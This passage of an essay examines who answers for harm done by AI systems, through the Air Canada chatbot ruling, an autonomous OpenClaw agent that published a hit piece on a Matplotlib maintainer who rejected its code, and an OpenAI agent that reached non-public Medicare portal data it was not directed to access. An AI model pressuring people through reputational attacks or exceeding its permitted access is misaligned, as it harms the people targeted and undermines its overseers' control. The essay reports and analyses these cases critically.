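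According to the tribunal's decision, quoted in *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (Sookman, 2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The tribunal concluded that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", though people often tell the story as if the airline itself had claimed that the chatbot was a person. The tribunal called the submission remarkable and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, like any static page. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, and that customers need not check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay $812.02 in total, according to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*.

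The airline's argument would have failed even if the chatbot had been a person. If a clerk at the check-in desk had given Moffatt the same advice, the clerk would have been answerable for it, and the airline would normally still have had to pay. So the tribunal did not need to decide whether chatbots understand reasons. Cases like this are evidence of where institutions put responsibility and why, but not of what machines are. Whatever the software is like, a tribunal has good reasons to hold liable the party that can pay and can prevent the next mistake.

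In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Mark Burgess (2026) starts instead from the assumption that no agent can promise anything on behalf of another. He infers that whoever accepts a service is responsible for accepting it. He would extend responsibility to AI agents when nobody can practically trace a decision to a particular human. But he also gives an agent's owner "ultimate responsibility" for it, and the end user final responsibility for using the service at all.

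That last step suggests that Moffatt took a risk by believing the chatbot, but the tribunal decided the opposite. The tribunal was right, because a company can speak only through someone or something else. If nobody could make promises on its behalf, it could never promise anything.

### An attack with no visible author

Unlike Moffatt, who always knew whom to sue, Scott Shambaugh did not know whom to ask about the AI agent that publicly criticized him in February 2026. Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. Willison's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) describes how a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun offered the project a small speed improvement. The contribution was clearly the work of an AI system, and Shambaugh closed the request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. In an article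 with the same title as Willison's, published on his own site, The Shamblog, Shambaugh called the agent's post an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model carry out long tasks with little supervision. It had its own accounts and a made-up human identity. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody could identify its operator for more than a week, so the agent was the only party anyone could address. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly in discussions that linked to its post instead of his account of events.

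The agent posted an apology, then immediately went on offering code to other projects. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues treat this as a sign that it could not learn from consequences. The inference is weak because someone can be sorry for attacking a critic and still want to contribute code. An attack on a second maintainer who turned the agent down would have been better evidence. The apology isn't much evidence of remorse either, since a language model can produce one whenever the conversation makes one likely.

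The operator came forward anonymously later that month. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he called the project a "social experiment" to test whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. He said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before it appeared, and he apologised to Shambaugh. In a later post, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, Shambaugh notes that the operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh adds that the operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

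Not having read the post is an excuse in Baum and colleagues' sense, and perhaps a fair one for the post itself. At that point the operator was a little like the driver who has his first seizure. For the next six days he was more like the driver whose doctor has told him to stop driving, since anyone running the agent could have seen what it had published. He owes an answer for those days in particular, but Shambaugh cannot make an anonymous person give one and seems to have received nothing beyond the two apologies.

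### The Medicare portal

In the third case, everyone knew which company to ask once they learned of the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It failed to reach non-public data at one government institute, then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records.

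OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff there found the email about 36 hours later. The news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI on 6 October. The chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes Kwon's opening statement, which began with an apology. He said that "our models accessed Australian government websites in ways they were not directed to" and that the company should have handled its response better.

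Kwon described the access as an accident, which is a partial excuse, but he gave reasons for the delay. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports him saying that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that its staff had seen the matter as a technical one and so wanted to contact technical staff on the other side. Kwon conceded that these reasons were not good enough. He said OpenAI would in future notify people even when it had only partial information. He also said it now monitored models in real time while testing them, and had told the government of New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours.

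This is close to what Smith means by answerability. Kwon gave a justification when asked, accepted the objection to it and said what would change. The committee questioned him, not the agent. Asking the model might have produced some evidence, but the experiments with hints give little reason to trust a model's account of why it did something. OpenAI had instead found the incident by searching the records of what its agents had done.

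The Prime Minister's office used the language of blame about the machine, referring to "a rogue AI agent", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government still did not excuse OpenAI, as Véliz might have feared it would. The committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable" in front of the company's representative.

It is less clear that OpenAI paid for anything except its own investigation. The company said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review possible incidents, and it had informed over 100 organisations worldwide. Services Australia's staff had to check and secure the portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly respond when asked at a November press conference whether OpenAI had avoided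 charges because it had not technically broken the law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news aggregator's summary, adds that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

At the same press conference, the government said it had accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and would create an AI safety regulator. One recommendation suggests an offence of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. The recommendations do not yet bind anyone. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that they ask officials to consider reporting rules without setting one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both conceded that reporting such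 incidents is currently up to them, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. The government plans to put an AI bill to parliament in 2027.

The proposed offence would fit Baum and colleagues' reply to Matthias. A prosecutor would have to show only that the company had failed to take reasonable precautions against harm of this kind, not that it could have predicted this particular intrusion or that the model had a guilty mind. The harder problem is finding out that there is anything to prosecute. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email.

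### Whether there is anyone to ask

That problem is old. Kun compares people affected by AI today with the English barons of 1215, who knew much less than the king about what he was doing and had little power over him. Under Magna Carta, any four of 25 elected barons could bring a complaint to the king and claim redress, and the 25 could use force if he refused. Kun sees this arrangement as including the questioning, discussion and sanction that make up accountability as Bovens defines it.

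Kun's example of success is an audit of pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants. In 2020 outside researchers checked whether the company correctly applied the four-fifths rule, under which each group's success rate must be at least 80% of the most successful group's. If 50 of 100 men pass the screening and only 38 of 100 women do, the ratio is 38/50, or 76%, so the software fails. The researchers also checked whether the software was trained on data about applicants' backgrounds, and whether an employee could produce an unfair model by mistake or on purpose. The company's staff helped them, and would have had 30 days to fix any faults before publication. Pymetrics passed the audit. Kun notes that the stage of discussion was missing, and a rejected applicant would still not have learned why the software rejected her.

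His example of failure comes from Houston, where a school district used a secret formula to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' test results. The district used the scores in decisions about pay and dismissal, although neither it nor the teachers could find out how the formula produced them. The teachers won in court about a decade after the district introduced the formula. The obstacle was commercial secrecy, which could hide a very simple formula just as well as a sophisticated machine.

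| Case | Who had to answer | Who asked | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pymetrics | The company's staff | Outside researchers | A published audit, which the company passed |
| Houston schools | The district, which could not explain the scores | Teachers and a court | The district stopped using the formula |
| Air Canada | The airline | Moffatt and a tribunal | Payment of $812.02 |
| Matplotlib | An operator who stayed anonymous | Shambaugh and people online | An apology |
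| Medicare portal | OpenAI | A parliamentary committee | An apology, new company practices and plans for new laws |

*No One to Blame* makes the bolder claim that some arrangements of people, software and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues compare being accountable with being a company director. Expertise alone doesn't make someone a director. An institution has to appoint them, and institutions appoint those they expect to be able to do the job. In some arrangements, they argue, there is nobody available who could answer for what happens.

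They drew up a list of 20 conditions that can produce this result, using 15 research papers and interviews with 27 people who work with AI. They turned each condition into a question and asked it about OpenClaw, mainly using the Matplotlib case. They detected 17 of the 20. OpenClaw has hundreds of contributors and no designated owner, its licence disclaims liability, and nobody can turn off its agents centrally. An agent can edit the file that describes its own character, and the standard version of that file includes "You're becoming someone". The researchers found no sign of the other three conditions: people deferring to the system's judgment, claims that it was too complex to govern, and commercial pressure.

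Several of the conditions hold for every AI system now in use, so 17 out of 20 is less serious than it sounds. Air Canada's chatbot was not a legal person and could not feel remorse, but the airline still paid Moffatt. The Matplotlib case was different because nobody could find the operator, which resulted from choices about identities, licences and default settings. If the platform had required a responsible person's name before giving an agent an account, Shambaugh could have had someone to ask.

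Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues accept that most of their conditions would disappear if people changed the arrangement. They claim that no effort can achieve accountability while the arrangement stays as it is, which is true but much less alarming than it sounds. They put the machine's own incapacity, which they say no engineering could remove, at the far end of their scale. This is claim (c) of the presupposition argument, and the interviews do little to support it. When an engineering manager says that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail", he is describing a problem with punishment, which does not show that no machine could give a reason and stand by it. The researchers also acknowledge that they studied a single, unusually autonomous system through three public sources.

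Still, the Matplotlib case shows that someone can already set up an agent so that nobody answers for it, at least for a while. The agent does not need a mind for this to happen.

### Rules about authors and persons

Scientific journals faced a similar question when several papers listed ChatGPT as an author. In January 2023 *Nature* and *Science* ruled this out. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many journals follow, requires every author to agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. In May 2023 it added that chatbots should not be authors because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of what they write. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises editors, also argued that a chatbot cannot declare conflicts of interest. One nursing journal issued a correction removing ChatGPT as an author of an editorial.

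These rules come closer to the presupposition argument than the Air Canada decision does, because they concern answering for claims rather than paying for losses. But journals also publish papers by people who died before publication, and the surviving authors have to answer readers' letters for them. An editor could reply that the dead author was able to defend the work while she was doing it. That is a good reply, but it makes the case against chatbot authorship depend on whether a chatbot can defend its work, which is partly an empirical question. Editors also have a practical reason to reject chatbot authors either way. If the figures are wrong, someone has to find the original data and correct the paper, and a chatbot's name would not tell readers whom to ask.

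Legislators have mostly been concerned with who pays. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways to handle damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. One long-term option was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good the damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year, partly because they thought the idea was based on an overestimate of what robots could do. The Commission never proposed such a status, and in 2020 the Parliament itself declared that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead places duties on the companies that supply and use AI systems, and a product liability directive from the same year treats software as a product.

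The 2017 suggestion was close to Leibo and colleagues' pragmatic case for giving AI agents some legal duties. It did not depend on robots understanding reasons, so its failure doesn't show that they can't understand them. Its critics had a good practical argument that insurance can compensate the victim without inventing a new kind of person.

Some American states have gone further and excluded AI personhood by law. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law also forbids government bodies to recognise plants, bodies of water, the weather or astronomical objects as legal persons. Given the range of this list, the legislature evidently did not examine whether AI systems can give reasons. It wants to keep legal personhood for human beings and their organisations, and to stop anyone from following the example of New Zealand, which recognised the Whanganui River as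 a legal person.

A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would deny AI systems legal personhood and declare them non-sentient. A legislature has the power to deny them personhood, but passing the bill would not change whether they can feel anything.
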